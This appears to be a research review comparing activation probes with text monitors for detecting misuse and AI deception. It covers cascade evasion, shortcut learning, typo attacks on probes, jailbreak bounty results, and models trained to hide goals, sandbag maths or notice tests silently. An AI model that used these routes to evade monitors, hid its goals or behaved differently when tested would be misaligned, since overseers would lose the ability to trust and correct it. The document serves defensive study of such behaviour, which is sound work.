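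ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of attacks and d is the difference between an attack's two ranks. Suppose the Haiku classifier ranks five attacks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the small text classifier ranks them 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 0.9. If the probe ranks them 2, 1, 5, 3, 4, the sum is 8 and ρ = 0.6. In the actual test, too, the probe agreed less with the Haiku classifier than the small text classifier did.

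The probe was nearly as accurate as the Haiku classifier, so its different ranking probably contained real information. The low correlation alone wouldn't show this, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero and would add nothing.

It is less clear that this information comes from reading activations. The probe used Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either text classifier. A text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 might also have made different mistakes from the Haiku classifier, but the published ensembles don't include one. In OpenAI's GPT-4o study, a probe and the model's written answer depended on the same model and question, and combining their scores brought no gain. Using two different models may therefore matter as much as using two kinds of monitor.

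### Attacks that never reach the language model

A cascade can catch an attack only if the probe passes it on:

share caught = share of attacks passed on × share of those that the language model flags

If the probe forwards 95% of attacks to the language model and the language model flags 98% of those, the cascade catches 93% of attacks. A perfect language model would raise that only to 95%. If attackers find a method that the probe forwards just 30% of the time, the cascade can catch at most 30% of those attacks. Merging the two scores doesn't raise this limit, because the language model never scores the attacks that the probe doesn't forward.

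Cunningham and colleagues warn that a cascade's good results on fixed test data may not last if attackers can easily find prompts that don't trigger the first stage. Attackers only have to fool this weaker monitor. People who tried to break Anthropic's production system had little success, but an operator with a different probe can't assume the same result.

A low threshold is the most direct protection against attackers who try to evade the probe. In Anthropic's system, the probe also keeps scoring as the reply grows, so an exchange that looks harmless at first can still reach the classifier later. An attacker therefore has to keep the score below the threshold until Claude has given away the information.

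The operator can also send a random sample of the remaining traffic to the language model, but this rarely finds uncommon attacks. If 10 in every million of these conversations are harmful, the model has to check 100,000 on average to find one. A second monitor that takes little compute and checks every conversation is more useful. Anthropic's self-assessment does this, although it doesn't stop the reply.

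Updates to the monitored model can also disrupt a cascade. If an update raises the probe's scores, more traffic goes to the language model and the system costs more to run. In the earlier cost example, if f rose from 5.5% to 15%, the total would rise from 1.5% to 3.9%. Lower scores are more dangerous because fewer attacks reach the language model, and operators may not notice because costs and complaints about refusals also fall.

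### What the companies run

Kramár and colleagues say their research informed Google's use of probes in Gemini, but they describe the cascade with Flash as an experiment, so their paper isn't evidence that Gemini uses a cascade in production. Their probes monitor only the user's input, while Anthropic's monitor the whole exchange. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that both companies' systems target misuse by users, not misconduct by the model itself.

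OpenAI's layered system, which also uses activation probes as its first stage, does look for such misconduct. For misuse, *Constitutional Classifiers++* cites OpenAI documents from 2025 that describe a fast filter for subjects such as biology, followed by a check that uses more compute. A filter for biology also sends students' homework to the second check. Anthropic's probe looks for harmful exchanges instead, so fewer exchanges should reach its second stage.

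Anthropic's safeguards now intervene much more often than the 0.05% measured on Sonnet 4.5 might suggest. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects, including cybersecurity, and a session can contain many queries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the newer model's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

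Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that some of Anthropic's production monitors are based on tools that turn activations into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The interpretability team considers monitoring activations more urgent than before because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

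*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to build such a tool. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training the two together rewards descriptions that preserve the information in the activation. This training needs no labelled examples of harm, so the tool could reveal a problem that nobody had trained a probe to detect. But a language model has to write every description, which takes far more compute than a probe's weighted sum, so the method is better suited to examining selected cases than to screening all traffic.

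## Do probes hold up on unfamiliar data and under attack?

Probes often do much worse on data from new sources, because they can learn patterns that predict the label only in their training data. More varied training data helps but doesn't solve the problem. Prompted language models have held up better on openly harmful requests, though a small one did worse than a probe at spotting instructions hidden in documents. Attacks can defeat both kinds of monitor. Anthropic's tests with human attackers are too small to show whether adding a probe made its safeguards harder to break.

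### How a probe learns a shortcut

A probe can learn any pattern that separates the two labels in its training data, including shortcuts such as a word, a topic or a writing style. In Smith and colleagues' data, for example, question marks were associated with harmless prompts.

If a probe has learned a shortcut, testing it on held-back examples from the same collection won't expose the problem, because the shortcut works on them too. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the last token's activations in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmful examples came from one public dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The classifiers were right at least 98.8% of the time on new examples from the same sources, but they caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench,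 two collections not used in training.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure. For example, a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. After GPT-4o reworded these versions in a different style, the probes flagged 17% or less. The researchers conclude that the probes mainly recognised phrasing and trigger words.

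The first result is strong evidence that structure matters, although some of the rewrites were odd. The instructions to GPT-4o suggested similar-sounding substitutes, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". The second result is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't reword the harmful requests in the same way. A probe that treated every reworded text as harmless would have produced the same numbers.

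The probes could also have learned shortcuts from the training data. Each dataset supplied at most 500 examples. ForbiddenQuestions, one of the two harmful training sets, consists of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions, so a probe could separate the two by detecting questions. The probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions did worst. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy at a fixed threshold, so some of the misses may come from shifted scores instead of a worse ranking.

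### Comparing a probe with a word counter

A classifier that only counts words gives a useful minimum for a probe to beat. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which compares how common each word is in harmful and harmless training texts. If the training set has equal numbers of both, the score is

score = Σ log(word's share of harmful text / word's share of harmless text)

with the sum running over the words in the prompt. Suppose "kill" makes up 8 of every 1,000 words in harmful texts and 1 of every 1,000 in harmless ones, so it adds log 8 = 2.1. "Python" makes up 1 and 5 of every 1,000, so it adds log(1/5) = −1.6. If the other words are neutral, "How can I kill a Python process?" scores 0.5, and a classifier with a threshold of zero flags it.

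On familiar data, this method's accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so vocabulary alone is nearly enough to classify these datasets. Wang and colleagues didn't run the method on the unfamiliar datasets, so the result doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words.

How much activations help depends on the task. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and jailbreaks. It reached only 0.83 when classifying text as positive or negative, compared with 0.97 for a method that used activations. Sentiment depends on how words combine, as in "not bad". A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on a jailbreak dataset may therefore be no better than a word-based classifier.

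A harder test uses harmless texts that contain alarming words. XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts, contrasts harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process, with harmful ones that use similar words, such as how to kill a person. Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts. This is consistent with the errors McKenzie and colleagues found with words like "emergency".

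Probes can do better if their training data includes such contrasts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on XSTest itself and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. On four open models, the probes had an AUROC 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, so they had clearly learned more than a list of alarming words.

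The probes' lead was less consistent on 2,474 prompts from other sources, ranging from 0.03 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, another public benchmark, they also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't, so they were still partly detecting how harmful a prompt sounded. An operator with many security researchers or crime writers among its users would get far more false alarms than a test on everyday requests suggests.

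### Leaving out whole datasets

Another check is to train on all but one dataset and test on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing, but 0.912 when the tested dataset was new. On three other models, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

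Some of this loss may come from how Fomin combined the scores. Each left-out dataset had its own probe, and Fomin pooled the scores from all 17. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. The result is still relevant, because an operator with a fixed threshold would also have trouble with such shifts.

Varied training data probably helps a lot. Wang and colleagues and Fomin both tested classifiers on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, reading the final token of the user's message, and both tested HarmBench and AdvBench:

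| Study | Harmful training data | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Fomin | All the other datasets with attacks | 42.8% | 90.8% |

Fomin also had far more examples and used a slightly different classifier, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. Even with all that data, the probe missed more than half of the HarmBench examples. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic data with matched pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, and these probes worked well on data from six outside sources. This suggests that careful pairing can matter as much as the amount of data.

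Probes may learn to recognize which dataset a prompt came from rather than whether it is harmful. A classifier trained on the same activations identified a prompt's source dataset correctly 89% of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so for those the source determines the label.

Showing that shortcuts cause the loss is harder. Fomin identified 14 sparse-autoencoder features whose weights depended heavily on a particular dataset, but removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.001 because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts explain the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight or removing the directions that best identify a dataset, also failed to close the gap.

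Adding a short instruction to classify the user's message, placed after the message, helped more. *Prompted to Discriminate* tested this on three open models, again leaving out whole datasets. The instruction raised the probe's AUROC by up to about 0.04 on average and improved it in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91. The instruction worked about as well with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign", so the gain doesn't come from attack-related words.

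That partly answers Wang and colleagues, since it shows that the activations can support better generalisation than a plain probe achieves. But the gain was small on Qwen3.5-9B, where the plain probe was already nearly perfect, and the paper does not claim that the improved probes detect harm itself.

### Typing errors

A probe can also fail on a familiar kind of request if the user types carelessly. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured how far a single typo turns a token's activation vector away from its original direction. The average was 43° to 56°, depending on the model and layer. If the vector's length R stays the same and it turns by an angle θ, the distance it moves is

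2R sin(θ/2)

For 50°, that is 85% of the vector's length. About ten tokens after the typo, the change in angle is less than 15% of what it was at the typo, so the effect is mostly local.

A probe that reads only the last token is therefore vulnerable to errors near the end of a message. The researchers trained one on 29 datasets and then made about three small changes to each test message, such as hitting a neighbouring key in the last word or ending a question with a full stop. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe then caught 85.4% of malicious prompts, down from 97.4%. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so an operator who checked only AUROC could easily miss the problem.

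Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.9. Adding a short fixed text after the message, so that the probe reads activations further from the typos, reduced it to 0.6. Training on messages with typos reduced it only to 3.7. When every second word contained a typo, even probes with attention or maximum pooling lost about 4 points, because no part of the message was clean.

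These were stress tests, and David and colleagues don't claim that real users make exactly these combinations of errors. A language-model judge found that the changes preserved the user's intent in 94.6% of cases, so a prompted monitor would probably handle most of them. But the researchers didn't test one as a detector, and it might lose some accuracy too.

### Do prompted monitors suffer less?

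A prompted monitor isn't trained on labelled examples of the task, so it can't learn shortcuts from them. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models they had probed (4 to 14 billion parameters) whether requests were safe. The models flagged 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, and almost none of the ordinary instructions in Alpaca and Dolly. Probes on the same models' activations had missed most of those harmful requests.

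This comparison leaves out the hardest cases. The researchers didn't give the prompted models the harmless rewrites or the XSTest prompts, so it's unclear how often alarming words would have caused them to misclassify prompts. HarmBench and AdvBench are well-known public collections of mostly blatant requests, and the models' training data may include some of them.

Fomin's comparison covers a wider range of attacks, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system processes for someone else. The table shows the share of each kind of attack that each of four monitors caught. The prompted monitor is Llama-3.1-8B, the same model the probe reads. PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard are fine-tuned safety classifiers, and neither can represent the tool descriptions that agents use.

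| Test | Probe | Prompted Llama | LlamaGuard | PromptGuard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | 64.7% | 85.8% | 97.4% | 36.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 59.5% | 60.0% | 28.9% | 48.5% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 53.1% | 7.1% | 27.4% | 37.3% |
| Attacks on agents through tools | 91.5% | 21.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 3.7% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 0.4% |

Prompted Llama and LlamaGuard were better than the probe when the harm was obvious, but PromptGuard 2 was worse than the probe. The probe was better than all the text monitors at detecting injections. It had an advantage there because it was trained on other injection datasets, though not the one being tested, whereas a prompted model has to infer from its instructions that a harmless-looking command in an email might be an attack.

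Llama caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions depending on which of four prompts it was given, but the prompt that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless texts. With the best usable prompt and equal false positive rates, the probe still caught 68% and Llama 46%. An 8-billion-parameter model is a weak baseline by current standards, so this is evidence against small prompted monitors but tells us little about large ones.

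Like probes, fine-tuned text classifiers can struggle with unfamiliar data when their training data is narrow. Fomin tested two small models that their developers had fine-tuned to detect prompt injection. One missed 92% of the instructions hidden in documents. The other caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

### Deliberate attacks

Attacks differ from typos and new topics because an attacker can keep trying different approaches until one evades the monitor. Attackers who optimise their inputs against a monitor can evade both probes and text monitors.

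In 2024, *Activation Monitoring* reported that simple probes were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and resisted attack better, whatever access the attacker had. It also found that the two kinds of monitor made unrelated errors. Anthropic's later work supports the idea that their errors differ, but the claim that probes resist attack better is less certain. In Google's tests on Gemini, the selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than prompted Flash (2.4% against 8.7%) but more newly generated attacks (42% against 21%). Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

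The largest tests with human attackers come from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 to people who could break its safeguards against weapons-related misuse. Participants had to find one method of getting Claude to answer eight forbidden questions. Anthropic counted it as a serious failure if a method worked on more than five of them, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

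| Safeguard | Model protected | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cascade without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Anthropic describes the system with the probe as the most robust of the four. Its failure rate is the lowest, but it rests on a single failure. If this system had the same failure rate as the cascade without a probe, the expected number of failures in 198,000 attempts would be

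198,000 × 5 / 569,000 ≈ 1.74

If failures are independent, the chance of seeing one or none is then

e^(−1.74) × (1 + 1.74) ≈ 0.48

So a probe that added nothing would produce a result at least this good about half the time. This calculation treats the other cascade's rate as exact, but that rate is based on only five failures. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the chance to about 51%.

Even zero failures wouldn't have shown that the probe helped, because that result would occur 18% of the time if the probe made no difference. Lowering that chance below 5% would take about 341,000 attempts without a failure. The counts are also consistent with the probe having made the system weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000 attempts with the probe, and 0.3 to 2.1 for the cascade without a probe.

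The attempts also weren't independent, because one person may submit thousands of variations on an idea, and a method that works can lead to others. These intervals therefore understate the real uncertainty. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe, or about 114 attempts an hour. *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't give total hours for the other three systems, so the four can't be compared by hours spent.

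The two cascades also protected different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer than Claude Opus 4 and may refuse more attacks even without a classifier. Comparisons with the two older safeguards are further complicated because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the cascades. A clean test would use the same attackers, questions and model, and change only whether the system includes a probe.

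The prize programme's results also understate what determined attackers can do. Experts outside the programme found methods that broke the version of the cascade that has no probe on all the questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Within the programme, nobody found a method that broke the system with the probe on all eight questions, and the one serious failure took 30 hours to find. This is good evidence that the whole system is hard to break by hand.

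## Can a probe detect misconduct that the text does not show?

Probes can sometimes detect misconduct that the text does not show. For example, they can often detect when a model falsely denies a goal that its training gave it, even though an honest model would write the same denial. In the tests on hidden goals, however, the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" identified the lies about as well as a probe did. When the monitored model writes out its reasoning, a language model that reads this reasoning has usually done better than a probe. Some deception probes with excellent AUROCs miss most of the misconduct when false alarms have to be rare.

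### Why the text may not be enough

Suppose a developer secretly trains one copy of a model to steer customers toward a particular cloud company and leaves another copy unchanged. A user asks each copy whether it has a hidden goal, and both write "No, I don't." A monitor that reads only the text must give both denials the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The copies have different weights, so their activations can differ in ways a probe might detect. The argument also applies to a model that behaves well because it recognises a test but never mentions the test in its text.

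Gao proves a limit on this advantage. Let O be everything the model has taken in, A its activations and Y the behaviour that the monitor has to predict. Then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the information that A gives about Y to someone who already knows O. It is zero because a fixed model computes A from O alone. A perfect reader who had studied enough of this model's behaviour would therefore gain nothing from its activations. A probe can have an advantage only because real readers are far from perfect and usually don't know how training has changed a particular model.

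To show that it can detect misconduct the text does not show, a probe has to beat a capable language model that gets the same text, including any written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning outperform monitors that see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. The sabotage probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues beat only monitors that couldn't see the reasoning, which is an easier test.

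Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim proposed a direct measure in 2025, the "black-to-white performance boost":

boost = performance with text and probe scores − performance with text alone

If a text monitor catches 80% of lies alone and 84% when it also gets the probe's scores, the boost is 4 percentage points. The boost is more useful than the probe's accuracy alone, because a probe that detects only obvious lies adds nothing to the text monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite this work among the comparisons in which probes did at least as well as text monitors, but describe the overall record as mixed. In one study they cite, access to internals didn't help an AI agent audit other models.

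### Apollo Research's deception probe

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B that many later studies build on. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes and retests the method. The researchers took simple factual statements, each following an instruction to be honest or deceptive, cut the last five words from each, and trained the probe on the last five tokens that remained. The shortened statement could usually still turn out true or false, so the probe had to learn from the effect of the instruction. In use, the probe's score for a reply is the average of its scores on the reply's tokens.

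The tests covered three kinds of deception: playing a character who has a reason to lie, concealing an insider trade, and answering questions wrongly to hide an ability. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless replies, the reported true positive rate was at least 96%.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that rate only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, but the probe judges whole replies by their average score. Suppose 98 harmless replies have 500 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two more have 5 tokens each, all scoring 3. A threshold just above 0 flags 10 of the 49,010 tokens, far less than 1%, but 2% of the replies. Correcting the error lowered the true positive rate on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

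The 1% rate also applies to replies to ordinary instructions. An honest reply in a tense scenario about insider trading could score higher than a recipe, so an operator would need to measure false alarms on honest replies in similar situations.

### Is the probe reading the intention or the words?

A 2026 transfer test on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters suggests that deception probes can learn the style of one dataset. Each probe was trained on replies from one of Apollo's three scenarios and tested on the other two. On new examples from the training scenario, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. Across scenarios they averaged 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

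Probes trained on role-playing did especially badly on the deliberately wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273, which means they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Reversing the scores would have worked here, but an operator would need labelled examples from the new setting to know that. The role-playing data is free dialogue, while the wrong answers are multiple-choice, so the probes may have learned features of the format, as misuse probes learn shortcuts.

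The test didn't include the 70-billion-parameter model, and two of the scenarios had fewer than 90 honest examples each. The most important limit is that Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the replies. The smaller models only processed them, so their activations can't contain a decision to deceive.

This weakens the case against Apollo's probe, but it also shows how much of the label can be inferred from the text. A probe on a model that didn't write the reply has only the text to go on, and such probes still reached about 0.9 on familiar scenarios. On the deliberately wrong answers, even the 1-billion-parameter model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99. A similar score for a probe on the model that wrote the replies would therefore be weak evidence that the probe had detected an intention.

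The same problem affects *AgentDecept*, a set of tests in which AI agents under pressure may falsify or conceal things. Its best probe detects falsification by Gemini agents with an AUROC of 0.979, but it uses the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processes the agents' transcripts. The result therefore doesn't show what Gemini's own activations would add to the transcripts. An operator could still use this method to monitor a model whose activations it can't access.

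A probe can also pick up the answer from the model's written reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes could detect that a model had changed its answer because of a hint, and they allowed the model's reasoning to mention the hint. On the two model families where they compared inputs with and without the reasoning, every probe had a higher AUROC when the reasoning was included, but a text monitor could have used the same clue.

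### Why it is hard to know when a model is lying

Testing a deception probe requires examples in which the model is known to have deceived someone on purpose. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need.

A model's false statement may be a learned habit rather than an attempt to deceive. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. In a more realistic experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications, and training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. The summaries alone don't show whether the model was deliberately hiding its bias from the monitor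 or had simply learned harsher wording for some applicants.

One way to test whether a model is trying to create a false belief is to change the situation so that the other party already knows the truth. A model that is trying to deceive should then adapt, while one acting out of habit should carry on as before. Each behaviour needs its own investigation, so large sets of reliable labels take a lot of work to produce.

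Researchers often get models to lie by having them role-play a fictional scenario, but the model may treat this as a request for a story. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, so a reply that contradicts its earlier answers may still be sincere.

Labels can also be wrong for simpler reasons. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check a public dataset in which a model is labeled as lying if it answers a question about hazardous science correctly in neutral conditions but wrongly under pressure. The checker disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. Errors in the original answer key may be one reason.

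Asking the model what it believes doesn't always help. Llama-3.3-70B, which many earlier experiments used, falsely confessed to hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking only for statements the model believes to be false. They infer what the model believes from clear evidence in the conversation, from its answers when nothing pushes it to lie, or from what it must have learned in training. This makes labelling easier but leaves out deception that uses only true statements.

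### Probes against a reader of the reasoning

Cooney and colleagues compared two probes with a text monitor, a comparison that could show whether probes have an advantage. The monitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the whole exchange, including any reasoning, and rated its confidence that the model had lied on a scale from 0 to 10. A rating of at least 8 counted as a lie. One probe was Apollo-style, and the other was a new probe that reads the activations at the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?"

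They first tested 31 open models that had instructions to lie about trivia questions. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies that a monitor flags and the share of honest replies that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows six of the models:

| Monitored model | Written reasoning? | GPT-5.5 Pro | Apollo-style probe | "Did you lie?" probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
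| GLM-5.1 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Yes | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-3-27B | No | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | No | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The text monitor was almost perfect when it could read the model's reasoning, but close to chance when there was none, because a wrong answer to a trivia question looks much the same whether the model lied or didn't know. The probes worked both with and without written reasoning, so they can be useful for monitoring a model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

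But the researchers removed the system prompt, which contained the instruction to lie, from the text monitor's input. The monitored model had still processed that instruction, so a probe could do well by detecting its effect on the activations instead of detecting the lie. An operator could normally give a text monitor the system prompt too. The strict cutoff of 8, which the researchers didn't tune, may also have lowered the text monitor's results.

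The text monitors in Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage tests didn't receive the agent's system prompt either. The probes could not have succeeded there just by detecting a secret instruction, because steps before the sabotage began counted as harmless.

Cooney and colleagues then tested lies that came from training instead of a prompt. They fine-tuned 13 models on seven hidden behaviours. Some models, for example, assume that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender, and others deliberately make mistakes on maths questions in English. The median balanced accuracy was 0.52 for the Apollo-style probe and 0.65 for the "did you lie?" probe. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.82.

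The Apollo-style probe failed partly because of its threshold. Its AUROC on these models was 0.75, so it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply about 75% of the time. The text monitor also had an advantage, because the researchers kept only lies whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They had no better way to confirm that the model was lying, so the test provides little evidence about models that also hide the belief in their reasoning.

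### Denials of a hidden goal

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results from probes on the same seven behaviours. They also trained an eighth model, which steers enterprise customers toward renting computer chips from the fictional company Bird Labs and denies doing so. They asked each model about goals it did and didn't have, and removed the reasoning before running the probe. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a hidden belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately fails at maths.

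These probes were trained on lies that a reader could detect from the conversation, such as a false report of what a tool returned, not on hidden goals. The result is therefore strong evidence that some signal of lying carries over from one kind of lie to another. The training data was far larger and more varied than Apollo's, and the best probes combine many tokens and several layers. Either difference could explain why these probes outperformed Cooney and colleagues'.

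A much simpler method did equally well. After the denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's probabilities for the two possible answers:

score = log p(No) − log p(Yes)

A model may answer "Yes" every time but be slightly less certain after a lie. If it gives "No" a probability of 3% after a lie and 0.1% after an honest reply, with "Yes" taking the rest, the scores are −3.5 and −6.9, which separate the lie from the honest reply. Across the eight models, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. An operator that can get these probabilities may not need a probe for this task. In the sabotage tests, however, the best probe caught more harmful steps than this method at a false positive rate of 1%.

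The results don't show that a probe would beat a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. The researchers kept only lies that such a monitor had caught and honest denials that it had not flagged, so the monitor would have been right every time on these examples.

A hidden goal may also be undetectable until something activates it. The Bird Labs model behaves normally with free users. The probe catches 94% of its lies at a 2% false positive rate when it denies its goal to enterprise customers, but flags only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. For the model that fails at maths, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. A check before release could therefore miss a goal that only appears with certain users, which is a reason to run the probe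 during use as well.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested Chinese models on politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest model, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98. But a reader who knew the facts could see the falsehoods in the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers by reading them, and the researchers kept only those it considered clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. The probes would mainly help an operator whose available text monitors repeat the same falsehoods.

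### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

Even a probe that detects a hidden intention may not produce usable alarms. Gao's October 2026 audit of activation monitors includes a test of whether they can predict misconduct. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B receives a tool result containing an attacker's instructions, and the monitors have to predict whether the agent will follow them before it takes its next action. The agent attempts each task ten times.

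A probe that averages activations over the whole input had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. But at a threshold chosen for a 5% false alarm rate, it flagged none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once.

The main difference is what counts as a false alarm. Gao allows false alarms on 5% of tasks, and a task counts as a false alarm if any harmless attempt is flagged. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless attempts and 2 for harmful ones. The AUROC is then 0.92, and a threshold that flags 5% of harmless attempts catches 64% of harmful ones. If the 5% limit applies to tasks instead, and the ten attempts are independent, the threshold has to rise from 1.64 to 2.57 and catches only 29% of harmful attempts. The real probe did even worse, so the stricter limit can't be the whole explanation.

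Access to activations brought no measurable gain in Gao's test. The main probe, which reads only the last token, caught two of the 38 tasks, as did a text monitor that combined word statistics with predictions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probe and text monitor together caught one. At thresholds chosen for 10% false alarms, all three raised false alarms on 19% to 20% of tasks, because the test tasks differed from those used to set the thresholds.

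Activations did help predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. On requests that weren't in the training data, adding the probe to a text monitor raised the share of refusals predicted at the 5% setting from 62% to 71%. This is still below the 80% that Gao had set as the minimum for a useful alarm.

The agent test covered one type of attack, one layer of one small model and slightly fewer harmful tasks than Gao had planned, so it doesn't show that probes generally fail at this. But the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had a similar problem despite its high AUROC. It caught 56.8% of harmful sessions when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%.

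### Putting activations into words

The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026 put activations into words without a target set in advance. With h for the original activation, ĥ for the version rebuilt from its description and h̄ for the average activation, the quality of the reconstruction is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

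A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. Anthropic's versions reach 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions preserve much but not all of the information in the activations.

The researchers used the method to look for unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In one safety test, Claude discovers that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and could use this to blackmail him. Claude declined to do so. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

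To measure this more widely, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as test-aware. In 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test in writing. Of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, 2 counted as test-aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

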